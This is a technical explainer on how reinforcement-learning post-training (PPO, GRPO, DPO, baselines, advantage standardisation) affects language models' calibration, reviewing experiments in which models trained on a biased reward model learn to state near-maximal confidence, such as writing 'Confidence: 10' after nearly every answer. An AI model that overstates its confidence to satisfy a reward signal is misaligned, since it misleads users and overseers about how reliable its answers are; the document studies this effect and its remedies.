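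| Baseline | Result of 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Half a point below the least noisy baseline | Runs settled quickly, some of them on the 0.7 arm |
| The least noisy baseline | Some runs settled on an inferior arm |
| Half a point above the least noisy baseline | Every run reached the best arm, though sometimes slowly |
| The policy's current expected reward | Runs reached the best arm, though sometimes slowly |

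The updates are equally noisy whether the baseline is half a point below or half a point above the value that minimises noise, but only the lower baseline trapped some runs, so noise can't explain the difference. Even the noise-minimising baseline can fall below 0.7, and then picking the 0.7 arm makes that arm more likely.

In a simpler test, two arms gave rewards of 1 and 0 and the baseline stayed at −1, so even the zero-reward arm had an advantage of +1. Chung and colleagues ran 100 trials of 200 steps at each of three step sizes. The share of runs that settled on the zero-reward arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

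Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, explain how a policy can get stuck permanently. Under natural policy gradient with positive rewards and no baseline, a run of inferior picks makes the probability of the best arm shrink exponentially. Suppose it starts at 10% and halves with every further inferior pick. The chance of never picking the best arm again is then

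$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times \dots \approx 0.81$$

If the probability shrank only in proportion to $1/t$ (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the product would fall to zero, and the policy would eventually try the best arm again. Mei and colleagues prove that subtracting the policy's expected reward keeps the probability from shrinking faster than this and, with a suitable learning rate, leads to the best policy. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline, but the baseline makes the policy follow its own samples less aggressively.

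### How much of this reaches PPO?

PPO does not use the natural policy gradient, which makes a large difference once the policy is nearly certain. In the example of two equal responses, with a baseline of 0 and a step size of 1, sampling a response that has a probability of 99% raises its log-odds by only 0.01 under the ordinary gradient, compared with 1.01 under the natural gradient. Under the ordinary gradient, the other response's probability shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so the policy eventually samples it again. Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result for the ordinary gradient in their two-armed problem, although they also saw committal behaviour with it in other tests. PPO's first step on each batch follows the ordinary gradient, which the optimiser then rescales. PPO also averages over hundreds of responses at a time, whereas the bandit policies learned from one pick at a time.

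A moving average of rewards could act as a low baseline, because it lags behind rising scores. With the 0.9-point lag from the earlier example, a response that scores 0.5 points below the current mean has an advantage of +0.4, so the policy reinforces it. The lag adds only noise to the updates, but this kind of noise makes a policy commit to the responses it samples. This is an inference from the bandit results, because neither study tested a moving average. The effect should fade once the mean score stops rising, because the gap then shrinks by a tenth each round and falls below 0.1 points after about 21 rounds. When scores fall, the average stays above them and has the opposite effect.

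Three parts of PPO should limit committal behaviour. One is the critic, which, once trained, predicts approximately the policy's expected reward, the baseline that worked in both bandit studies. However, the critic can lag, particularly at the start of training. If it predicts 0 while typical responses score 3, the baseline is 3 points too low. Developers usually train the critic faster than the policy, which shortens the lag.

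Whitening the advantages removes a baseline error that is the same for every response, but without an accurate critic it leaves errors that differ between prompts. In the earlier example, the batch mean was a low baseline for the high-scoring prompt and a high one for the low-scoring prompt. If the bandit results carry over, the policy would commit too readily on the first prompt and be slow to commit on the second.

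The KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Suppose the reference model writes each of the two equal responses half the time, and chance has moved the policy to 99% for one of them. With $\beta = 0.05$, the penalty gives the rarer response an advantage of $0.05 \times \ln 99$, or 0.23 points, over the other. A lag of 0.9 points is larger, but its effect on the log-odds averages zero, while the penalty always favours the rarer response.

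Committal behaviour mainly affects the confidence in token probabilities. A policy that by luck puts 99% on one answer is overconfident if that answer is right 60% of the time. If the two responses just word the same answer differently, the concentration of probability on one of them doesn't indicate whether the answer is correct. The policy could also commit to one confidence number, and if it already wrote 9 more often than 3, it would probably settle on 9. But a low baseline doesn't in itself favour high numbers, and neither study compared a policy's confidence with its accuracy.

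### When the group mean is not neutral

A baseline leaves the expected update unchanged only if it does not depend on the sampled response. Some rewards break this condition because they depend partly on how each response compares with the others in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that subtracting the group's mean reward can then make the policy far too concentrated.

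They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. If 60% of people there say yes, the model should say yes 60% of the time. The reward for an answer was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the fraction of the other responses in the group that gave the same answer. This reward is sound in the sense that the group's average is highest when the model's distribution matches the survey's.

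With two responses per question, however, subtracting the mean removes the penalty for duplicates. In the 60/40 example, two yes answers earn 0.2 each, so both have an advantage of zero. A yes and a no earn 1.2 and 0.8, so their advantages are 0.2 and −0.2. Only the mixed pair gives the policy a training signal, and that signal always favours the majority answer.

The squared distance from the survey distribution was 0.197 before training and 0.491 after GRPO with two responses per question. On 97% of the test items, at least 90% of the trained model's samples gave the same answer. Dropping the baseline reduced the distance to 0.131. A corrected estimator, which also credits each response for its effect on the rest of the group, reduced it to 0.081. Larger groups reduced GRPO's distance too, but only to 0.181 with four responses and 0.179 with eight.

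These GRPO runs did not divide by the group's standard deviation, so the baseline alone caused the collapse. The collapse was in the model's token probabilities, since each answer was a single letter with no stated confidence. The problem does not arise when a reward model scores each response on its own, as in ordinary RLHF.

### Dividing by the spread of a group

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards can make the policy overconfident when the policy states a probability and chance decides the outcome. For example, an event might happen 70% of the time, and a group might contain two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.99. Each forecast's reward is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule.

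| Outcome | Chance | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.99 | Standardised, 0.7 | Standardised, 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | −0.36 | −0.01 | −1 | 1 |
| Event does not happen | 30% | −1.20 | −4.61 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.61 | −1.39 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The average raw reward is correctly higher for 0.7, because 0.99 loses heavily when the event does not happen. Standardisation shrinks that loss to the same size as the small gain when the event does happen. Only how often each forecast scores higher then matters, and 0.99 scores higher 70% of the time. The same is true of any higher forecast compared with any lower one, so training with groups of two pushes the policy to the highest number available.

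Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that larger groups have the same problem. They rewarded forecasts with this logarithmic score and compared GRPO with PPO, RLOO and a version of GRPO that subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation.

The synthetic test had 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true rate of yes answers, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A table of adjustable weights stood in for the language model. For each category, it produced a single token, a probability from 0.01 to 0.99.

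The second test used data from real experiments. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, predicted whether reducing one gene's activity with the gene-editing technology CRISPR would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. Given the gene's name and 15 genes that marked the pattern, it answered with a percentage from 1 to 99. The data covered about 2,000 targeted genes, with equal numbers of strong and negligible effects, and evaluation used genes absent from training. Each group had four responses.

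| Method | ECE, synthetic | AUC, synthetic | ECE, CRISPR | AUC, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

Here ECE measures the gap between the forecasts and how often the answer was yes, and AUC is the chance that a yes case has a higher forecast than a no case. In the synthetic test, the policy trained with GRPO ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The true rates above one half average about 0.75, so the expected gap is 0.99 − 0.75 = 0.24, very close to the measured ECE. The AUC fell because the policy now gave the same forecast for a true rate of 0.55 as for one of 0.95.

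Accuracy did not reveal the overconfidence. With forecasts above 0.5 counted as a yes, all four methods had an accuracy of 0.75 on the synthetic data and 0.67 or 0.68 on the CRISPR task. PPO's clipping of probability ratios was not the cause, since its ECE was still 0.008 with an extremely tight clipping limit of 0.001 and ten updates per batch of synthetic data.

The GRPO figure for the CRISPR task shows the effect of continued training rather than GRPO's best performance. For the other three methods, Bereket and Leskovec picked the checkpoint with the best validation reward, which was always step 180. They also evaluated GRPO at step 180, although its validation reward had started to fall much earlier. Stopping GRPO sooner would probably have given a less overconfident model.

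### Why the forecasts run to the extremes

All the forecasts in a group face the same outcome, so the divisor depends on what that outcome was. Write $S_1(c)$ for the reward of forecast $c$ when the event happens and $S_0(c)$ for its reward when it does not. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average rewards of the policy's forecasts in the two cases, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ their standard deviations. For an event with true probability $p$, the expected advantage in a large group is approximately

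$$A(c) \approx p\,\frac{S_1(c)-\mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{S_0(c)-\mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

Without the divisors, $c = p$ would have the highest advantage, because the reward is a proper scoring rule. The divisors change the weights on the two outcomes from $p$ and $1-p$ to $p/\sigma_1$ and $(1-p)/\sigma_0$. The policy therefore learns as if the true probability were

$$\tilde p = \frac{p/\sigma_1}{p/\sigma_1 + (1-p)/\sigma_0}$$

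If $p = 0.7$, $\sigma_1 = 0.1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.3$, the weights are 7 and 1, and the target moves from 0.7 to 0.875.

Bereket and Leskovec estimated the spreads numerically for the logarithmic and Brier scores and found that $\sigma_0$ becomes larger than $\sigma_1$ as forecasts concentrate above one half. They expected other strictly proper scoring rules to behave similarly but did not prove this in general.

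A short argument covers any smooth proper scoring rule when the forecasts in a group lie close together around some value $m$. If $m$ were the true probability, forecasting $m$ would have to be optimal, so the slope of the expected reward there must be zero:

$$m\,S_1'(m) + (1-m)\,S_0'(m) = 0$$

For forecasts close to $m$, the spread of the rewards is proportional to the size of the slope, so $\sigma_0/\sigma_1 \approx m/(1-m)$. Putting this into the formula for $\tilde p$ gives

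$$\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p} \approx \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m}{1-m}$$

The odds of the target are the true odds multiplied by the odds of the policy's current forecast. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, this means:

| Current forecast | Target |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.93 | 0.97 |

If the true probability is above one half, training pushes a policy that already forecasts it correctly to forecast higher, and the target moves further towards one as the policy follows. The target moves towards zero in the same way if the true probability is below one half. This fits the synthetic result, where every forecast ended at 0.01 or 0.99.

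Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. A constant much larger than both spreads would make the two divisors nearly equal and bring the target back to $p$. The usual constants are tiny, so they do little to correct the target unless the forecasts in a group are almost identical.

### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to events with any number of outcomes. Let $q_k$ be the true probability of outcome $k$ given the evidence, and $\sigma_k$ the spread of the policy's rewards when $k$ happens. In the limit of a large group, standardisation replaces the target $q_k$ with

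$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/(\sigma_k+\epsilon)}{\sum_j q_j/(\sigma_j+\epsilon)}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant. The target stays correct only if every outcome has the same spread. When the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, the target is sharper than the truth. Otherwise the division may flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. For example, true probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 with spreads of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.44, 0.33 and 0.22. The derivation holds the evidence and the policy fixed, so it gives the direction of an update and does not say where a whole run will end.

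Ye and colleagues tested the division on GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. The model searched a dated news archive and gave a probability to each possible outcome of events from Polymarket, a prediction market. Training used 1,028 events, most of them forecast on several dates, with 16 attempts in each group. The researchers trained with and without the division for each of two rewards, the Brier score and the logarithmic score. They then scored 3,188 forecasts on 230 later events. The Brier score below sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it can reach 2.

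| Reward in training | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Logarithmic | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Logarithmic | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

Before training, the model had a Brier score of 0.731, so training improved the forecasts without the division and made them worse with it. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, slightly better than the run that combined the logarithmic reward with the division.

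Invalid forecasts received the worst possible score, and they account for about half of the Brier-score difference between the runs trained on the Brier reward. The pair trained on the logarithmic reward gives a cleaner comparison because both runs had few invalid forecasts, and the difference there was just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only the forecasts that were valid in both runs of a pair, the versions without the division still scored significantly better, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. The worse scores came mostly from poor calibration, and the forecasts were too sharp, as in the binary experiments.

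In one case in Gao and colleagues' 2026 study of group rewards, the division made a policy less concentrated. The model chose one of four answers with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, and each response earned a bonus for differing from the others in its group. The table shows the probability of the best answer at the point where training should settle, and the results from trained 9-billion-parameter models.

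| Group size | Without the division, predicted | With the division, predicted | With the division, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.686 | 0.695 |
| 6 | 0.813 | 0.814 | |
| 8 | 0.792 | 0.713 | 0.717 |

GRPO's division moved the settling point by up to 0.19, and the size of the shift had no simple relationship to group size. The settling point is the policy's probability of choosing an answer, so the result concerns token probabilities. The reward depended on the rest of the group and did not score a stated forecast, so the result does not contradict the overconfidence that Bereket and Leskovec found. It does show that the division can shift what a policy learns in either direction.

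### Does whitening over a batch have the same effect?

Whitening in PPO also divides by a standard deviation, but it takes that number from a whole batch. A batch of several hundred questions contains many outcomes of each kind, and they all share one divisor $\sigma$. The expected advantage of a forecast then keeps the right balance:

$$\frac{p\,\big(S_1(c)-\mu_1\big) + (1-p)\,\big(S_0(c)-\mu_0\big)}{\sigma}$$

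Dividing by the batch's standard deviation changes the size of the update but leaves the best forecast at $c = p$. A single outcome has only a small effect on the divisor, so any reweighting is small. In a batch of 512 rewards with a standard deviation of 1, for example, a reward 4.6 points from the mean raises the standard deviation by about 2%. The reweighting would be larger in a very small batch, or in one where nearly every question had the same outcome. REINFORCE++ with baseline should also avoid most of the problem, because it too uses the batch's standard deviation.

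Bereket and Leskovec's results may already confirm this for PPO. They define PPO's advantage as the reward minus the critic's prediction, with no division, but do not state whether their training code also whitened the advantages. If it did, PPO's ECE of 0.038 on the CRISPR task is direct evidence that whitening over a batch is safe. Otherwise, the argument still needs to be tested.

The rewards in all these forecasting experiments came from observed outcomes, not from a learned reward model. PPO's low ECE therefore shows that its critic and clipping do not necessarily make stated probabilities overconfident when the reward is sound. If PPO inflates stated confidence when trained on a reward model's scores, the scores are a more likely cause than PPO itself.

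GRPO's reweighting of outcomes also requires the reward for a given response to vary by chance. A typical reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so the division has no separate outcomes to reweight. With such a model, the risk is the magnified score bias described earlier.

The same reweighting could occur if developers used GRPO to train a model's confidence in its own answers, with a proper scoring rule applied to whether each answer was correct. Suppose the model gives the same answer every time it sees a particular question, and is right on 70% of such questions. The answers in each group are then all right or all wrong, just as each group of forecasts shared one outcome, and the model's stated confidence should drift towards certainty. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, they share one divisor, which should weaken the effect. The overconfidence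 would therefore be worst on questions where the model keeps giving the same answer, including when that answer is wrong. This is a prediction from the formula, and none of these studies tested it.

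## Does PPO on a biased reward model make language models overstate their confidence?

PPO on a biased reward model probably does make language models overstate their confidence, at least when the training prompts ask for a confidence score. In the most direct test, by Leng and colleagues, a Llama model trained this way came to write "Confidence: 10" after nearly every answer. The same experiment is much weaker evidence that PPO worsens calibration in general, because calibration error often fell after ordinary PPO. Token probabilities also become overconfident during the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but few studies isolate PPO's contribution.

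### Token probabilities before and after training

A base model, which has only learned to predict text, tends to have well-calibrated token probabilities, and RLHF tends to make them overconfident. Researchers usually trace this finding to Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023).

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. They used the probability a model assigned to an option's letter as its confidence in that option. They ran the instruction-tuned versions with and without the chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. They also asked the models to state, as a percentage, how likely each option was to be correct.

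| Model | Token ECE, base | Token ECE, tuned | Token ECE, tuned with chat template | Stated ECE, base | Stated ECE, tuned with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.348 | 0.513 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.173 | 0.414 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.454 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.404 | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.456 | 0.713 |
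| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.521 | 0.677 |

Instruction tuning raised the token ECE of every model, by 0.131 on average, and the chat template added another 0.027. Accuracy also rose, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the higher ECE. Stated confidence was already badly calibrated in the base models and got worse in all six. These ECEs cover all four options of each question, only one of which is right, so a model that gave every option 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75, and Gemma 3 (4B) came close to that.

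Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, found a similar change when models wrote short factual answers. Across five pairs of models and 22,267 questions, the ECE of the token probabilities rose from between 0.017 and 0.097 before post-training to between 0.262 and 0.400 after it. However, accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in every pair, which could account for a good part of the rise. The study's counts of wrong answers given with near-certainty also differ between tests (1,768 for the tuned Qwen3-8B in one and 924 in another), so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

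Both studies compare models before and after a process that usually includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) separated the two stages in one family of models based on Mistral-7B. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model were fairly well calibrated, but the model also trained with DPO was clearly worse.

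They attribute the difference to what each kind of training rewards. Suppose a model gives its top answer to a certain kind of question a probability of 70%, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability towards 60% would reduce the model's average loss on the next token, so training on text tends to correct the mismatch if the model can distinguish such questions from others. Training on a reward for preferred answers has no such built-in correction.

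The optimal policy from the earlier section can be overconfident even when the reward model gives no bonus for sounding confident. Suppose the reference model gives one answer a probability of 60% and another 40%, and the first is right on 60% of such questions. If the reward model scores the first answer 0.1 points higher and $\beta = 0.05$, the optimal policy gives it a probability of 92%. It is reasonable for the reward model to score the more likely answer higher, but the policy's token probabilities are now overconfident, because that answer is still right on only 60% of such questions.

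*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared supervised learning, GRPO and DPO by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B with each method on the same data for seven tasks. Supervised learning gave an average ECE of 0.034 and an AUC of 0.879. GRPO gave a lower AUC of 0.809, and DPO showed a similar pattern. Qwen3-4B had been through GRPO before these experiments, so supervised learning can apparently restore calibration that reinforcement learning has damaged.

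None of these comparisons isolates PPO. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) comes closer by comparing the base Llama 2 model with its RLHF-trained chat version. The base model was well calibrated on individual wordings of a question, while the chat model's answers changed more when the wording did. But the chat model had also gone through other post-training, and the study doesn't measure which kinds of answers the reward model scored highly.

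### The experiment by Leng and colleagues

Leng and colleagues used PPO to train Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which had both been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They used a published reward model for Llama and trained their own for Mistral on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs. The Llama reward model had a strong bias towards high numbers. In the RewardBench test described earlier, it favoured the high score after a rejected response in 2,785 of 2,962 cases.

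The first run used ordinary PPO on 20,480 prompts, none of which included an instruction to state a confidence score. A second run, PPO†, used the same prompts and reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn prompts had an added instruction to end the response with a confidence score from 0 to 10.

They then tested the models on six sets of questions:

- GSM8K, 1,319 school maths problems
- SciQ, 1,000 science exam questions
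- CommonsenseQA, 1,221 questions about everyday knowledge
- TruthfulQA, 817 questions that invite common misconceptions
- Object Counting, 1,000 questions about how many objects a text mentions
- Professional Knowledge, questions from four MMLU subjects, including law and medicine

Every test prompt asked for a confidence score. In the direct-answer version, the model gave only its answer and the score, within 16 tokens. In the other version it first explained its reasoning, with a limit of 256 tokens. The table gives the direct-answer results for Llama3-8B.

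| Test set | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, PPO | Accuracy, PPO† | ECE, start | ECE, PPO | ECE, PPO† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.122 | 0.110 | 0.105 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 |
| SciQ | 0.873 | 0.911 | 0.904 | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.718 | 0.764 | 0.775 | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.411 | 0.465 | 0.441 | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 |
| Object Counting | 0.483 | 0.491 | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 |
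| Professional Knowledge | 0.480 | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 |

### Did ordinary PPO make calibration worse?

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration compared with the starting model, with higher ECE and lower AUC. But in their table, ECE fell on four of the six datasets, and one of the two increases, on Object Counting, was only 0.003.

The rest of their results also give the claim little support. They compare two models before and after ordinary PPO, using two ways of answering and six test sets, for 24 comparisons in all. ECE rose in 11 of them and fell in 13. It rose most consistently for Mistral with direct answers, on five of the six test sets, but never by more than 0.017. The claim about AUC has somewhat more support, since AUC fell in 15 of the 24 comparisons.

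ECE can fall while a model becomes more confident, because ECE also depends on accuracy. When Llama explained its reasoning on GSM8K, PPO raised its accuracy from 0.548 to 0.739 and lowered its ECE from 0.437 to 0.257. We need the average stated confidence to tell whether PPO also changed the numbers the model wrote.

### Recovering the average stated confidence

Leng and colleagues plot the distribution of confidence scores for some models, but their main results give only accuracy, ECE and AUC. The average can be recovered from the first two if the model is overconfident in every bin. The absolute values in the ECE formula then make no difference, and

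$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\big(\text{confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big) = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

so the average confidence is accuracy plus ECE. If the model is underconfident in some bins, the sum is too high, which makes it an upper limit. This is most likely to matter on SciQ, where the model is usually right. The confidence figures below are arithmetic from the published results for Llama3-8B with direct answers, while the AUCs are as published.

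| Test set | Average confidence, start | Average confidence, PPO | Average confidence, PPO† | AUC, start | AUC, PPO | AUC, PPO† |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.983 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| SciQ | 0.966 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.505 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.926 | 0.937 | 0.997 | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.890 | 0.988 | 0.551 | 0.544 | 0.525 |
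| Object Counting | 0.988 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Professional Knowledge | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.996 | 0.518 | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| Average | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.997 | 0.551 | 0.545 | 0.507 |

Ordinary PPO raised stated confidence on all six datasets, but only by 0.011 on average, while accuracy rose by 0.026. On CommonsenseQA, the gain in accuracy would have lowered the model's ECE from 0.208 to 0.162 if its confidence had stayed at 0.926. The ECE fell only to 0.173, so the rise in confidence cancelled about a quarter of the improvement.

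PPO† had a much larger effect. On CommonsenseQA its average confidence was 0.997. If the model writes only whole-number scores, any score below 10 means a confidence of 0.9 or less, so at most 3% of its answers can have scored below 10. On GSM8K and Object Counting the average was 1.000 and the AUC was exactly 0.5, as they would be if the model always wrote 10. About nine in ten of its GSM8K answers were wrong.

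The fall in AUC also fits the earlier arithmetic on a bonus for high numbers. On SciQ, the confidence scores helped to tell right answers from wrong ones at the start (AUC 0.607) and after ordinary PPO (0.651), but were nearly useless for this after PPO† (0.505).

### What the comparison between PPO and PPO† isolates

Ordinary PPO is a poor test of the reward model's bias towards high confidence ratings, because its training prompts did not include instructions to give a rating. If the policy never writes "Confidence: 9" during training, the reward model never scores it above "Confidence: 3". Any effect on stated confidence would have to be a side effect of rewarding something else, such as a more assertive tone.

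In PPO† the policy did write confidence scores, and the same reward model scored them. Average accuracy for Llama with direct answers was almost the same in the two runs, at 0.541 and 0.538. So nearly all of the rise in average ECE, from 0.411 to 0.459, came from higher stated confidence, as one would expect from a bonus for high confidence that does not depend on whether the answer is right. At most about 5,000 responses with confidence scores were enough to produce this rise.

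The result is much weaker for Mistral. The next table averages the recovered confidence over the six test sets.

| Model and way of answering | Start | PPO | PPO† |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, direct | 0.941 | 0.952 | 0.997 |
| Llama3-8B, with reasoning | 0.930 | 0.942 | 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B, direct | 0.947 | 0.958 | 0.966 |
| Mistral-7B, with reasoning | 0.961 | 0.970 | 0.971 |

Moving from PPO to PPO† added about 0.045 for Llama, both with direct answers and with reasoning. For Mistral, it added 0.008 with direct answers and almost nothing with reasoning. The weaker KL penalty and larger learning rate in the Llama runs could explain the difference. Mistral's reward model may also have had a smaller gap between high and low numbers.

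Another weakness of the comparison is that the results tables give a single run for each setting, without error bars. Confidence rose from PPO to PPO† in all 12 of the Llama comparisons, but they all come from one pair of trained models, so a chance difference between those two training runs could show up in all 12.

The extra instruction may also have had effects of its own. It was identical every time, so PPO† trained on a less varied set of prompts. Its Llama model scored 7.81 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 8.00 for ordinary PPO, and Leng and colleagues suspect that the repetition lowered the score. The two Mistral models scored 7.83 and 7.84. The instruction also made the policy write a confidence score repeatedly during training, and the policy might have converged on 10 simply because it already wrote high numbers most often.

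The two corrected methods, PPO-M and PPO-C, provide some evidence against that last explanation. They train on the same kind of prompts, and both had a lower ECE than PPO† on all six sets for Llama with direct answers. So asking for scores does not lead to constant tens under every reward. But the corrected rewards favour low numbers after poor answers, so these runs don't show what would happen if the number had no effect on the reward. A cleaner control would be to delete the confidence line before the reward model scores the response and make no further adjustment. None of the five models in the main comparison was trained this way.

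### How much overconfidence was there already?

For Llama with direct answers, most of the overconfidence was present before PPO. The average ECE was 0.427 before any PPO and 0.459 after PPO†. The starting model already gave 98% confidence on maths problems that it got right 12% of the time, and its scores carried little information about which answers were correct, with an average AUC of 0.551. PPO† then removed most of the remaining variation in those scores.

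This fits the high stated ECEs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found in base models. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that pretrained models are overconfident before reinforcement learning. One possible reason is that the models imitate human writing, and people may not state doubt as often as they should.

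Stated confidence also depends on whether the prompt presents an answer as the model's own or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models gave percentages 18 points higher, on average, when the same answer was presented as their own. In a test like the one by Leng and colleagues, models always rate their own answers, so the results probably reflect the higher level. This could raise the stated confidence of all three Llama models, but it doesn't obviously explain why PPO† would be higher than PPO.

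### Does it take PPO?

DPO models also state high confidence, although DPO trains without a critic, a separate reward model or sampled responses. Leng and colleagues tested published models on CommonsenseQA and found that a PPO-trained Llama and a DPO-trained Tulu 2 both gave high confidence scores more often than the models they started from.

Their results for other DPO models allow the same calculation. With direct answers, a published Llama3-8B DPO model had an average stated confidence of 0.984 over the six sets, up from 0.950 in the supervised model it started from. The average for a DPO version of the Mistral model rose from 0.947 to 0.952. DPO raised Llama's stated confidence more than ordinary PPO did, but the two Llama experiments used different starting models and training data.

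This makes it unlikely that PPO itself is necessary for overconfidence. The preference data could still be a cause, because DPO learns from the same kind of comparisons as a reward model, and Tulu 2's implicit reward has the same bias towards high confidence scores.

The rise in confidence after DPO is also weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because the Llama model's average accuracy rose by more (0.059) and its average ECE fell from 0.523 to 0.498. Ordinary PPO produced the same pattern with smaller changes. Only the step from PPO to PPO† clearly raised the Llama model's confidence without raising its accuracy.

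### Rewards for correctness alone

Another explanation for overconfidence is that scoring rules ignore confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* describes the argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give zero points for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and the model is right with probability $p$, guessing earns $p$ on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Training or selecting models on such scores therefore favors those that always guess.

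Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers. In the version that Tan and colleagues analyse, a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$, where $t$ is a chosen threshold. As in the trivia game described earlier, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right is above $t$.

However, guessing is not quite the same as overstating confidence. Suppose the model always answers and states a confidence $c$, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The expected reward is then $p$, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model has no incentive to state a higher or lower $c$. Tan and colleagues compare this reward with one that adds the Brier term described earlier, under which the model does best by stating $c = p$.

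Tan and colleagues nonetheless place the correctness-only reward at the overconfident end of their range of rewards. It is the limit of a series of rewards that penalise overconfidence less than underconfidence. In the limit both penalties are zero, so a model that starts out overconfident would have no incentive to correct its stated confidence, which could still drift for other reasons.

A correctness-only reward could explain why a model stays overconfident or answers questions it should decline, but it explains the PPO† result poorly. Both runs by Leng and colleagues used a learned reward model instead of a correctness check, and both were evaluated on the same tests, which required an answer and a confidence score every time. The runs differed in whether the policy had written confidence scores for the reward model to judge.

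## Can a moving average in the reward calculation prevent overconfidence?

A moving average of rewards can reduce overconfidence when it serves as a reference point inside the reward, but so far it has not prevented it. PPO-C, a version of PPO that Leng and colleagues built this way, had a lower ECE than ordinary PPO in all 24 of their comparisons, yet its Llama model still claimed about 91% confidence on maths problems that it got right 10% of the time. The improvement came mostly from the model stating lower confidence overall, and it became little better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The improvement also depended on updating the average as the scores changed. With the average frozen, the model became as overconfident as PPO†, the control run in which the unrepaired reward model scores the confidence numbers.

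### How PPO-C calculates the reward

PPO-C keeps the original reward model and uses the same prompts as PPO†, some of which ask for a confidence score from 0 to 10. For a response to one of those prompts, it does the following:

1. It reads the confidence score and rescales it to a number $s$ between 0 and 1.
2. It deletes the score from the response and has the reward model score the bare answer, which gives $\hat r$.
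3. It updates the moving average, $\Delta \leftarrow 0.1\,m + 0.9\,\Delta$, where $m$ is the mean of $\hat r$ in the current batch.
4. It pays the reward

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)\,(s - 0.5)$$

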